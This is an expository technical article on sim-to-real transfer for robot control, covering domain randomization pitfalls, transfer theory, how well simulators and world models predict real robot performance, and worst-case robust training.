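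A wider range, from 0.3 to 0.9, does cover the wet floor. The robot now stops in time only if friction is at least 0.408, so with uniform sampling it fails in $(0.408-0.3)/0.6$, or about 18%, of draws. If the training constraint allows an average failure rate of 20%, this policy is acceptable. But the average can be misleading, because the real floor's friction is not redrawn at random before every stop. If it is 0.3, the robot fails every time.

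A test that permits no failures would catch this policy quickly, since it has only about a 2% chance of completing 20 runs. But if the policy failed in only 0.1% of draws, it would have about a 25% chance of passing all 1,375 runs, and the real floor could still be in that 0.1%.

The delay is an unmodelled effect. On a floor with friction 0.6, which is well inside even the narrow range, the robot stops in 1.36 metres in simulation but needs 2.16 metres in reality. With the delay, it fails on every floor with friction below 0.68, which is 45% of the range from 0.5 to 0.9. No friction value reproduces the real motion, in which the robot continues at full speed for a fifth of a second and then slows down normally.

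However, friction of 0.38 without a delay would give the same total stopping distance of 2.16 metres. A policy that can choose its speed and has learned to be careful on slippery simulated floors might therefore cope with the delay by accident. This is probably part of why broad randomization often helps with effects that nobody modelled. A policy with memory could lose this protection, because it might estimate from earlier braking that friction is 0.6, calculate that it needs only 1.36 metres to stop, and brake too late.

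Engineers can detect only one of the three errors, averaging, using the simulator alone. To detect the wet floor or the slow brakes, they need information from elsewhere, such as a friction measurement or a bench test of the brakes. Even without that information, if the policy cannot stop on a simulated floor that could plausibly exist, they have a good reason not to deploy it.

### Nearly perfect simulators and an unsafe policy

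As and colleagues constructed an example in which averaging plays no part, because all the simulators are identical. It has one decision. From the starting state, the robot takes action $a_1$ or $a_2$, and chance then sends it to one of two states, where it remains for ever. In the "busy" state it receives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step. In the "idle" state it receives neither. The two actions differ only in how likely they are to lead to the busy state:

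| Action | Probability in every simulator | Probability in reality |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $\tfrac12 + \eta$ | $\tfrac12 + 2\eta$ |
| $a_2$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12 + \eta$ |

The simulators are wrong by $\eta$ for both actions, and wrong nowhere else. The cost limit is $d = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\tfrac12+\eta\right)$.

With $\eta = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that reaches the busy state collects a total discounted cost of $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, so the limit is $0.6 \times 9 = 5.4$. In simulation, $a_1$ has a cost of 5.4 and $a_2$ has a cost of 4.5. Both satisfy the limit and $a_1$ earns more reward, so training selects $a_1$. In the real system, $a_1$ has a cost of $0.7 \times 9 = 6.3$, which breaks the limit. The robot would have been safe with $a_2$, whose real cost is 5.4. Since the simulators are all the same, no choice of $\mu$ changes the result.

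The construction works for any $\eta$ up to one quarter, but the violation shrinks with $\eta$. At $\eta = 0.001$ the limit is 4.509 and the real cost is 4.518, a difference few engineers would worry about. The example therefore shows that a policy that only just meets its limit in simulation has no margin for error. Training tends to produce such policies whenever reward and risk rise together, as they do for a robot that gets more reward for moving faster.

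A safety margin would have solved the problem here. Lowering the training limit from 5.4 to 4.5 would have allowed only $a_2$. The required margin of 0.9 is exactly what the team's Wasserstein bound adds to the simulated cost. But the engineers would have to know $\eta$ to calculate the margin, and the simulators contain no information about $\eta$.

### When theory predicts successful transfer

There are also positive results. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that a policy trained only in simulation can do nearly as well in the real environment as the best policy designed for it. They measure the reward lost over a run of $H$ steps:

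$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^*_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

Here $V^*_{\text{real}}$ is the highest expected reward that any policy could earn in the real environment, and $V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$ is what the trained policy earns there. The team assumes that training finds the policy with the best average reward over all the simulators, and that this policy has memory. It also assumes coverage, meaning that the real environment is one of the simulators.

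The proof depends on coverage. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely simulators, and some comparison policy loses at most $C$ in each, relative to the best policy for that simulator. The trained policy has the best average, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses add up to at most $MC$. None of these losses can be negative, because no policy beats the best one, so the loss in any one simulator is also at most $MC$. This limit applies in reality if the real environment is one of the $M$ simulators, but otherwise the argument gives no limit on the real loss.

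Chen and colleagues then look for a good comparison policy. If the simulators are clearly distinguishable, it can begin by trying actions whose results differ between them, rule out the simulators that do not fit, and then behave optimally for the one that remains. Without clear differences the proof is harder, and the loss of the trained policy is at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

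Getting from any state to any other takes at most $D$ steps on average. The bound on the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the run length $H$, so the loss per step approaches zero as runs get longer. In the worst case, a loss of order $\sqrt{DMH}$ is provably unavoidable.

A policy can never lose more than $H$, so the bound is informative only when it is smaller than $H$. With just ten simulators and $D = 10$, and ignoring the unspecified constant, that requires about 1.7 million steps, or more than nine hours at 50 steps per second. The result explains how transfer can work in principle, but the bound is far too loose to certify a particular robot.

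Real projects sample parameters from continuous ranges, so the number of possible simulators is infinite. The corresponding limit is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) \le \frac{C}{m_\rho} + L\rho$$

where $m_\rho$ is the probability of drawing a simulator within distance $\rho$ of the real environment, and $L$ limits how quickly the policy's reward changes between simulators near the real one. Dividing by $m_\rho$ creates a conflict. A wider range is more likely to include reality, but each draw is less likely to land near it. If engineers double the width of ten independent ranges and sample uniformly, $m_\rho$ falls by a factor of about 1,000, and the first term of the bound rises by the same factor. Fickinger and colleagues attribute the poor scaling partly to the fact that uniform randomization ignores real data, and they study ranges fitted to recordings instead.

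The assumption behind $D$ is that the robot can reach every state from every other within a limited time, so nothing it does is permanent. This assumption matters even more for safety. Chen and colleagues consider it natural for many robotic tasks. It holds for an arm that can always return to its starting position, but not for a robot that can drive off a ledge and be unable to return. They also prove that their framework needs the assumption, because without it the loss can be proportional to $H$, the worst possible order.

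Two simulators might differ only in which of two floor panels gives way. Stepping on one is the only way to determine which, and if that panel gives way, the policy gets no reward for the rest of the run. The theory therefore leaves out the irreversible failures that rule out real trials.

Even where every mistake is reversible, the result concerns only lost reward and does not limit unsafe events. Its comparison policies learn about the real environment while operating in it. A loss equal to 100 steps' reward is only 1% over 10,000 steps, but for a drone, those could be the 100 steps in which it learns how strong the wind is.

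### Results for linear systems

More exact results exist for *linear quadratic control*, a standard problem in which engineers can calculate most quantities directly. The next state is a weighted sum of the current state $x_t$ and the control input $u_t$, plus random noise:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

The controller sets $u_t = K x_t$, and the objective is the sum of squared states and squared inputs. Domain randomization samples different matrices $A$ and $B$ and searches for the single $K$ that minimizes the average objective.

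Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, use $n$ experiments on the real system to estimate $A$ and $B$ and construct a region that contains the true values with high probability. They then randomize uniformly within that region. They prove that, once $n$ is large enough, the resulting controller's excess cost on the real system falls in proportion to $1/n$. No method can beat this by more than a constant factor as $n$ grows.

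Here coverage follows from the data, as long as the real system is linear. But the experiments require sending random inputs to the real system, so this method can't be used if nobody can operate the system or if random inputs are dangerous.

An example in the paper shows why allowing for some uncertainty is useful. Without control, a system multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step, so it slowly diverges. An engineer estimates the factor as 1.01 and designs the best controller for that value. This controller subtracts 0.0424 times the state, which reduces the real factor only to 1.0076, so the system still diverges. A controller designed for the worst case over a suitable interval around the estimate would have stabilized it.

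In computer experiments on a system with three state variables, domain randomization also needed less data to stabilize the system than a controller designed as if the estimate were exact. The team could not prove this advantage because, when the region is wide, it could not rule out a controller that performs well in most of the region but very badly near the true system. This is the same averaging error as the braking robot's, and it can occur even with full coverage.

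*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that training finds the controller with the best average performance over a finite sample of systems, if the systems are similar enough and the starting controller already stabilizes all of them at a cost not too far above the optimum. The paper also gives a way to find a controller that stabilizes them all. With the paper's scaling of the costs, however, the matrices of any two systems may differ by no more than about two millionths. The team describes this as a technical condition of the proof, and training may well succeed for much wider ranges. But the theorem does not apply to friction ranges like those used in robotics. The theorem also concerns only the optimization, so it gives no guarantee for a real system outside the distribution.

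Two papers from 2026 extend this work. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, develop a different training algorithm that keeps every sampled system stable after each update. They assume one controller can stabilize every system in the distribution, and their stability proof covers the sampled systems.

*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that memory can make it possible for one controller to stabilize different systems. For example, suppose $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$, where $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. A controller $u_t = k x_t$ stabilizes the system only if $a + k$ lies between −1 and 1. No single $k$ works for both systems, because $k$ must be negative when $a = 1.1$ and positive when $a = -1.1$. But the controller $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$,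 which remembers the previous state, stabilizes both.

The same controller works for every $a$ between −1.21 and 1.21, so it also works slightly beyond the two systems it was designed for. If the real system has $a = 1.25$, the state eventually grows by about 5% per step, and testing on the two simulated systems would not reveal this.

In these papers, any evidence that the randomized simulators cover the real system comes from real data. Where a result is only about the simulated systems, it does not address coverage. The case that matters most in practice, a simulator with the wrong structure, remains open. In their paper on sample efficiency, Fujinami and colleagues call robustness to such errors a key explanation for the success of domain randomization in robotics, but leave its theory to future work.

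## How well do simulated and stand-in tests predict real behaviour?

Experiments can measure how much harm a simulator with the wrong structure does, a question that theory does not settle. Researchers run the same policies in a stand-in and on a real robot, then compare the scores. The stand-in may be a second simulator, a laboratory, a detailed digital copy of a room, or a neural network that predicts video. If the scores agree for enough policies, a team might rely on the stand-in to evaluate the next policy without a real run.

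### Nine navigation policies

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre room in 3D and loaded the scan into Habitat, a navigation simulator. They had trained nine policies in other simulated buildings to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point. Each policy attempted five routes, three times each, in each of three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, both in the real room and in its digital copy. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours.

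All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in the simulated copy of the room, but their success rates in the real room varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, where 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones and 0 means no linear relationship.

One cause was how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped, and the policies had learned to cut corners by sliding. Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of motor noise. The best combination, with no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation to 0.844. The noise model came from motion-capture measurements of robots, and the team suspects that those measurements did not match conditions in the room.

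The improvement is real, but the team chose the settings using the same runs that produced the 0.844, and it did not test the repaired simulator with a new policy. With only nine policies, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.97, which does not account for picking the best of 22 combinations. The team knew to switch off sliding only because real runs had exposed the problem, and a policy trained later might exploit a different flaw.

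### What a correlation leaves out

Most of these studies report the Pearson correlation. If policy $i$ has a real success rate $x_i$ and a simulated success rate $y_i$, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

*SimFoundry* (2026), a system that builds simulated scenes, notes that this number does not directly measure whether the simulator ranks policies correctly, so it adds the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these differences over all policies. A value of 0 means the simulator ranked every pair correctly. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, also uses the *mean bias error*, the average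 of $y_i - x_i$.

A simulator can score perfectly on both correlation and ranking and still dangerously underestimate how often policies fail. Suppose three policies fail in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs, but in 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones. The correlation is 1 and the rank violation is 0, yet every policy fails ten times as often as the simulator predicts. The mean bias error does show the discrepancy, at 18 percentage points. Engineers could fit a line to the three points and use it to correct the next policy's score, but they would be assuming that the next policy falls on the same line.

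The correlation also depends on which policies are compared. Suppose real success equals simulated success plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Among policies whose simulated scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is $20/\sqrt{20^2+10^2}$, or about 0.89. Among a shortlist of good policies whose scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation with the same simulator is about 0.20. A team choosing between finished candidates usually has a shortlist like this.

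### Studies of robot arms

Simulated tests predict real performance much better when the simulator closely copies the real set-up. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared policies that learned four tasks from real demonstrations. Their scores on a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with their real scores, so policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robot. In a simulation that copied the real conditions more closely, the correlation was 0.895.

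Later studies mostly use close copies of real scenes. *WorldComposer* (2026) compares four kinds of policy in digital versions of real scenes. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs scenes and matches the positions of objects in simulated and real runs. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) renders scenes from a cloud of small coloured blobs fitted to images, and covers soft toys and rope, which are hard to simulate. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) takes its real results from existing test programmes, including RoboArena, which spreads real trials across several institutions. *X2Real* (2026) tests a single policy on many tasks, so its correlation indicates which tasks are hard but gives no direct evidence about which policy is better.

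| Work | What it compared | Agreement in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* | successive versions of policies on three tasks, 16–27 runs per version | similar trends, but some absolute rates differ |
| *MolmoSpaces* | policies that pick up objects, with results from 752 real tasks | correlation 0.96 |
| *WorldComposer* | four kinds of policy on three tasks | correlation 0.91 |
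| *DREAM* | three policies on two tasks | simulated success 7–14 points too low, with one exception |
| *X2Real* | one policy across tasks | correlation 0.96 on general tasks, 0.74 with precision tasks included |

These results are much better than the first ones for navigation, and they are a good reason to use simulation to choose which policies to test in real trials. In one soft-toy task, the simulated and real scores both peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had fallen sharply by 7,000, so a team could have used the simulator to pick the better version.

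The results for individual tasks are less reassuring. The policy in *X2Real* put glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. On another task, it succeeded in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated runs, but it did the task differently in simulation than in reality. Behaviour can therefore differ even when scores are similar, which matters if one way of doing the task is riskier.

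There is also reason to expect worse agreement for policies trained with domain randomization. The policy in *X2Real* had seen no simulated data, and the policies in the 2023 study had learned from real demonstrations, so none of them could have learned the simulator's flaws. Kadian and colleagues tested policies that had each trained in the simulator for 500 million steps, and those policies exploited it. High agreement for policies trained on real data may not carry over to policies trained entirely in simulation.

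All the agreement figures in the table required real runs of the policies being compared. A team that has such figures can score a new policy in simulation alone if it assumes the policy will behave like the earlier ones. This assumption is reasonable for another version from the same training run, but much weaker for a policy that moves faster or uses contact differently.

Rare failures barely affect the figures. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%, and few of these tests used many more runs than that for each version of a policy. The scoring also ignores severity. In *SimFoundry*, a run scores 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, so a robot that misses a cup gets the same score as one that hits a person. Kadian and colleagues stopped any run after 40 collisions to protect the robot. These choices are sensible for comparing policies,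 but they produce little evidence about the failures that would rule out a real trial.

### Learned world models

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what happens next, often as video, from recent camera images and the robot's actions. The policy acts on the predicted images, so the network takes the place of both the robot and the room. Engineers do not have to specify friction or stiffness by hand, which makes the approach attractive for rope and loose material.

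*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested four kinds of policy, including earlier versions saved during training, on pushing a T-shaped block, routing a rope, grasping a mug and sweeping a pile. Each policy started from 20 positions per task in both the world model and reality, and the two sets of scores had a strong positive correlation on every task. Some scores in the world model were slightly too high. *DREAM*, which used a reconstructed scene, had mostly found scores that were too low, so engineers cannot assume that a stand-in will underestimate real performance.

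The 20 starting positions came from the same distribution as the world model's training data. This makes the test fair for ordinary operation, but a dangerous policy may take the robot into situations that are missing from the recordings. If no recording shows the robot falling down a staircase, the model has to extrapolate, and it may predict that the robot keeps walking.

He and Xu stress that realistic images do not prove that a world model correctly predicts the consequences of an action. They call for tests of contact and physical consistency, followed by checks on real hardware, because otherwise "training and evaluation may share the same model error". A policy could learn to exploit the world model, as Kadian and colleagues' policies exploited sliding, and still pass a test in the same model.

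### Adding a few real runs to many simulated ones

If a few real runs are possible, simulation can make them more informative. Let $Y$ be 1 if a real run fails and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the result of a simulated run from the same starting position. A team makes $n$ matched pairs of runs and a much larger number $N$ of extra simulated runs. It can then estimate the real failure rate as

$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - S_i)$$

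The first term is the simulated failure rate, and the second corrects it using the pairs. The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, as long as the starting positions represent real use. Statisticians call this a *control variate*.

The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between $Y$ and $S$. With the best weighting of the two terms and very many simulated runs, $n$ real runs give an estimate about as precise as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ real runs would without simulation. Twenty real runs are then equivalent to about 27 if $\rho$ is 0.5, and about 105 if it is 0.9.

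Here $\rho$ measures whether the same policy fails from the same starting positions in simulation and reality, whereas the correlations in the table above compare average scores across policies or tasks. A simulator could rank ten policies perfectly without predicting which individual runs will fail.

The method also needs real runs of the policy being evaluated, and it helps least with rare faults that the simulator does not model. If none of the 20 pairs contains a failure, every correction is zero. The simulator may predict one failure in a million runs, but showing that failures from an unmodelled cause are rare takes as many real runs as it would without a simulator.

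### Does randomization cause the transfer?

A randomized policy's success on the real robot does not prove that the randomization range covered reality. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) tested how much the randomization itself contributed in three robot-arm tasks: reaching a point, pushing a block, and tilting a plate so that an object slides to a target.

One group of policies trained without randomization, and another trained with conventional domain randomization of up to 67 parameters. For a third group, the simulator kept its physical parameters fixed but applied small random forces to the joints and objects. A further variant added sensor noise and delays. For policies without memory, the table gives success rates on the first two tasks and, for the plate, the share of runs in which the object fell off.

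| Training | Reaching, simulated / real | Pushing, simulated / real | Falls from plate, simulated / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 100% / 19% | 100% / 19% | 0% / 100% |
| Domain randomization | 99% / 62% | 55% / 33% | 8% / 0% |
| Random forces | 100% / 86% | 100% / 81% | 0% / 57% |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 99% / 71% | 64% / 38% | 10% / 14% |

Varied training clearly helped, because the policies without it had the lowest real success rates in reaching and pushing. But random forces did at least as well as domain randomization and took only a few hours to tune, while the physical parameters took several days. The difference between 86% and 62% in reaching could be chance, since each method had only 21 real runs, but the difference in pushing is less likely to be.

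The simulator with random forces used a single friction value and a single mass for each object, so the success of the policy trained in it cannot have come from sampling the right friction or mass. The policy probably learned to recover from being pushed off course, regardless of the cause. This helps in practice because a policy can cope with effects that nobody modelled. It also means that a successful transfer is poor evidence that the real robot's properties lay inside the range used in simulation.

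In the plate task without randomization, the object never fell in 50 simulated runs but fell in all seven real ones. With domain randomization, it never fell in reality, but it never reached the target either. Across all ten methods tested, including those with memory, the simulated and real fall rates have a correlation of about −0.3. That figure is very uncertain because each method had only seven real runs, and the simulators differed, since each method was simulated under its own training conditions. Even so, nobody could have used these simulated fall rates to choose a safe policy.

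Two of the methods in the experiments estimate the robot's dynamics while it moves, and earlier publications had evaluated them only by transfer from one simulator to another. In the reaching task, one succeeded in 97% of simulated runs but only 5% of real ones. The other failed even in simulation, and its pushing policy was too dangerous for full trials on the arm.

Valassakis and colleagues used real data to set the randomization ranges, comparing simulated movements with those of a simple scripted controller on the real arm. They also allowed themselves up to two adjustments after testing trained policies.

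Work on legged robots suggests that success may also depend on the simulator's structure. He and Xu describe a 2018 project in which Jie Tan and co-workers could not get a four-legged robot to walk by randomizing the dynamics alone. The team first had to improve the simulated motors and then randomize only what remained uncertain. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and co-workers replaced the formula for another four-legged robot's motors with a neural network fitted to data, and policies trained in the improved simulator worked on the robot.

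He and Xu conclude that better simulators, randomization and adaptation during use can all help, but that separating their effects requires experiments that change one at a time. They graded 185 claims about transfer, including 43 about transfer from simulation to reality. In 34 of those 43, the experiment isolated the part that was supposed to transfer, but only three of those 34 also reported how much results varied between trials or training runs. They found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims.

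### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real

A laboratory can serve as a stage between simulation and real use, as test tracks do for carmakers and test facilities do for spacecraft engineers. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2022) turned this idea into a training method with a statistical guarantee. The robot had to cross a furnished room using a camera, without hitting anything.

1. In the Sim stage, the robot trains in 500 simulated rooms with randomized furniture and camera angles. It learns two policies together. One heads for the goal, and the other is a backup that keeps away from obstacles. A random vector drawn before each run changes the robot's style, such as the side on which it passes a chair.
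2. During training and use, a learned safety estimate predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle. If the next action would bring it too close, the backup policy takes over.
3. In the Lab stage, the robot practises in $N$ more realistic rooms. Both policies stay fixed, and training changes only how often the robot uses each style. The starting distribution of styles is $P_0$ and the adjusted one is $P$.
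4. The team calculates a lower limit on average performance in new rooms of the same kind, then runs the robot in real ones.

The limit comes from *PAC-Bayes* theory, which bounds how much worse a system can do on new examples than on its training examples. If a run scores between 0 and 1, and a collision gives 0, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_{\text{new}}(P) \;\ge\; R_{\text{lab}}(P) - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

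$R_{\text{lab}}$ is the average score in the Lab rooms, and $R_{\text{new}}$ is the expected score in new ones. The KL term measures how far training has moved the distribution of styles. It prevents the robot from getting a good guarantee by memorizing the Lab rooms.

The formula subtracts much less when there are more rooms. With $\delta = 0.01$ and no change in styles, it subtracts 57 percentage points for 10 rooms, 19 for 100 and about 7 for 1,000. Hsu and colleagues use a slightly tighter version but still recommend at least a few hundred rooms. Few laboratories could furnish that many, so the Lab stage in their experiments was also a simulation, with room layouts from a design dataset.

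For these realistic rooms, the method guaranteed a collision-free run with probability 0.794, compared with 0.367 for an earlier method without the backup policy. In tests on new simulated rooms, actual safety exceeded the guaranteed level. The team then ran a four-legged robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces. The method did better than the alternatives they tried, and the results were consistent with the guarantee.

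The hardware result is encouraging, but 30 runs are a weak check on a guarantee that allows a collision in about one run in five. The guarantee also assumes that real rooms, including their images and physics, come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. If the Lab is simulated, this is the coverage assumption again. A physical Lab would remove much of the problem, but the robot would still have accidents while practising there. In the realistic rooms, the method had 23% fewer safety violations during training than earlier methods, but many remained.

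### Measuring the gap one step at a time

Engineers can sample the gap between a simulator and a robot. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) do this in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* without running the new controller on the robot. They start with a simple model that represents the robot as a point with a heading, a forward speed and a turning speed.

Each sample involves sending the real robot to a random position, giving it a random command and comparing its next position and heading with the model's prediction. The largest error in $N$ samples is $\Lambda_N$. By the same reasoning as for runs without a failure, we can say with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$ that the error of a new sample from the same procedure has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of exceeding $\Lambda_N$.

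They then test the new controller in simulation, adding a random error of size up to $\Lambda_N$ at every step. They record the worst safety score from 300 simulated runs, which gives 95% confidence that at least 99% of such runs would score no worse.

The team tried the method on small wheeled robots and on a four-legged one. For the wheeled robots, 600 samples gave a bound that holds for at least 99.5% of steps, with 95% confidence. For the four-legged robot, 100 samples gave 97%. The team rejected controllers in simulation until one passed, then ran it on the hardware without further tuning. The wheeled robots completed all 40 of their randomized tests, and the four-legged robot completed all 10. These results alone are compatible with failure rates of up to about 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged one.

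The samples must come from the target robot, in the conditions where it will work. Samples from a copy in a laboratory would measure only the gap for that copy. The controller that collects the samples can be simple, though. Akella and colleagues used one that drives the robot to a chosen point, then sent random commands, each held for a second or more. The four-legged robot's existing walking controller kept it balanced, and the new controller set only where the robot went. The method would be much harder to use for a new policy that controls the legs directly, because random commands to the leg motors would probably make the robot fall.

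The guarantee applies only to the states and commands that the sampling procedure produces. A new controller might spend most of its time making sharp turns between obstacles, where the error could be larger. The chance of exceeding the bound also grows with the length of the run. If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding it, a run of 200 steps has about a 63% chance of exceeding it at least once. At the four-legged robot's 3% per step, this is almost certain. One larger error need not cause a crash, but the 99% from the simulated test does not apply to real runs.

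The simulated errors also accumulate less than some real ones, because the simulation draws a new random error at each step and many of them cancel. Along a single direction, 200 independent errors drawn uniformly between $-\Lambda_N$ and $\Lambda_N$ typically add up to about $8\Lambda_N$. On a sloping floor, or with one worn wheel, every error could point the same way and the total could reach $200\Lambda_N$. The random test would almost never produce such a run, even though the error at each step would be within the measured bound.

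## Can training for the worst case replace the test?

Worst-case training searches for the simulated conditions in which the current policy does worst, to find bad runs that random tests almost never produce. It then trains the policy to cope with those conditions. If the policy then stays within its cost limit even under the worst conditions, a real trial might seem unnecessary.

### The worst case in symbols

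A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single dynamics $p$ with a set $\mathcal P$ of possible dynamics, the *uncertainty set*, and scores a policy by its return under the least favourable member. *ADARL* (2025) traces the idea to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The constrained form applies the same reasoning to safety:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P} J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal P} C_p(\pi)\le d$$

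The worst case for reward can differ from the worst case for safety. For a drone that has to reach a target in front of a wall, a headwind may reduce reward the most while a tailwind is most likely to cause a crash.

If the real dynamics $p^*$ belong to $\mathcal P$, then $C_{p^*}(\pi)$ cannot exceed the maximum over $\mathcal P$, which is at most $d$. Worst-case training therefore removes the averaging error of ordinary domain randomization, but its guarantee still requires $\mathcal P$ to contain the real dynamics.

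The engineers also have to choose the set. *Fuz-RL* (2026) takes one nominal model and includes all dynamics within a chosen distance of it. Like most work in this field, it lets the uncertainty vary separately for each state and action, a property called *rectangularity*. The worst case can then be calculated one step at a time:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\big[V(s')\big]\Big]$$

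This makes the problem easier to solve but can be too pessimistic. The worst case may combine a light load at one step with a heavy one at the next, although a real load's mass stays the same.

The worst case can rarely be calculated exactly for a neural-network policy. *ADARL* notes that the inner minimum becomes much harder to find when the set is continuous. Even if Peng and colleagues had tried only the two ends of each of their 95 ranges, they would have had about $4\times10^{28}$ combinations to test. Programs instead sample simulators or train an *adversary*, a second network that disturbs the first. The policy is therefore trained on the worst conditions that the search found, but the set may contain worse ones.

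The safety limit adds another difficulty. Many constrained training methods subtract a penalty for unsafe behavior from the reward and adjust the penalty's weight until the policy meets the limit. For ordinary constrained problems, the best value found this way in theory equals the true best value. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, constructed a robust problem with two states and two actions in which the two values differ. Methods that rely on a weighted penalty may therefore miss the best safe policy. The team proposed a method that doesn't use one and tested it in a grid world and on a simulated car climbing a hill.

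### The price of a wide set

The braking robot from the earlier example has to stop within 2 metres. Without a brake delay, its highest safe speed on a floor with friction coefficient $f$ is

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{2fg\times 2}\approx\sqrt{39.24\,f}\ \text{metres per second}$$

The most slippery floor in the set is the worst case, so the lowest friction value alone determines the speed. The last column shows what happens if the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.1.

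| Lowest friction in the set | Highest safe speed | Time to travel 100 m | Stopping distance at friction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.43 m/s | 23 s | 10 m |
| 0.3 | 3.43 m/s | 29 s | 6 m |
| 0.2 | 2.80 m/s | 36 s | 4 m |
| 0.1 | 1.98 m/s | 50 s | 2 m |
| 0.05 | 1.40 m/s | 71 s | 1 m |

If the lowest friction in the set is 0.3, the robot may drive at 3.43 metres per second, but on a floor with friction 0.1 it needs three times the permitted distance to stop. Extending the set to 0.1 prevents this accident and lowers the permitted speed to 1.98 metres per second. Unless the robot can measure friction before it needs to brake, it has to drive that slowly on every floor, even if no real floor is that slippery. As the lowest friction in the set approaches zero, so does the permitted speed.

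A wide set can also protect against errors that it does not include. With a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, a robot driving at 3.43 metres per second still stops in time on any floor with friction above about 0.46, because it has enough spare stopping distance there to absorb the delay. On the worst floor in the set, with friction of 0.3, it has no spare distance, so the delay makes it stop too late, after 2.69 metres.

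Widening the set of systems a policy must handle can also make the problem impossible. For example, no single memoryless controller stabilizes both the linear system with $a=1.1$ and the one with $a=-1.1$. Slowing down is not always the cautious choice either, since an aeroplane that flies too slowly stalls.

### Leaving out impossible environments

The method that Lanier and colleagues propose, feasible adversarial robust reinforcement learning (FARR), addresses sets that are too wide. It counts a simulator setting as feasible if some policy can earn at least a benchmark return $b$ there:

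$$\Xi_b=\Big\{\xi\in\Xi:\ \max_{\pi'}J_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi')\ge b\Big\}$$

The policy then trains for the worst setting in $\Xi_b$. Nobody has to list the feasible settings in advance, because the adversary may propose any setting but receives a large penalty if a policy trained specifically for that setting cannot reach the benchmark.

In the paper's simplest example, a robot must fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which one holds it. The middle cabinet is awkward to reach and the right one is locked. The robot loses points for a failed attempt. An ordinary adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to try. If the adversary receives a penalty of 500 for choosing the locked cabinet, it puts the bowl in the middle one, and the robot learns always to try.

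A second example shows that worst-case training can produce self-destructive behaviour. A simulated agent searches for a hidden goal on a small platform surrounded by lava. It loses 1 point for each step without finding the goal and 15 points for entering the lava, which ends the run. A run lasts at most 20 steps. An ordinary adversary always hides the goal in the lava. The agent would lose 20 points by searching the platform, so it learns to jump into the lava at once. Domain randomization led to the same behaviour because most of the possible goals were in the lava. FARR, with a benchmark of −10, excluded the goals in the lava, and its agent searched the platform.

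Lanier and colleagues also tested three simulated walking or running robots pushed by random horizontal forces. FARR produced good worst-case rewards on every benchmark they tried, while the alternatives did so only on some. All these tests were in simulation. The adversary's proposals came from random search, and each one required training an extra policy, which would take a lot of computation with dozens of parameters.

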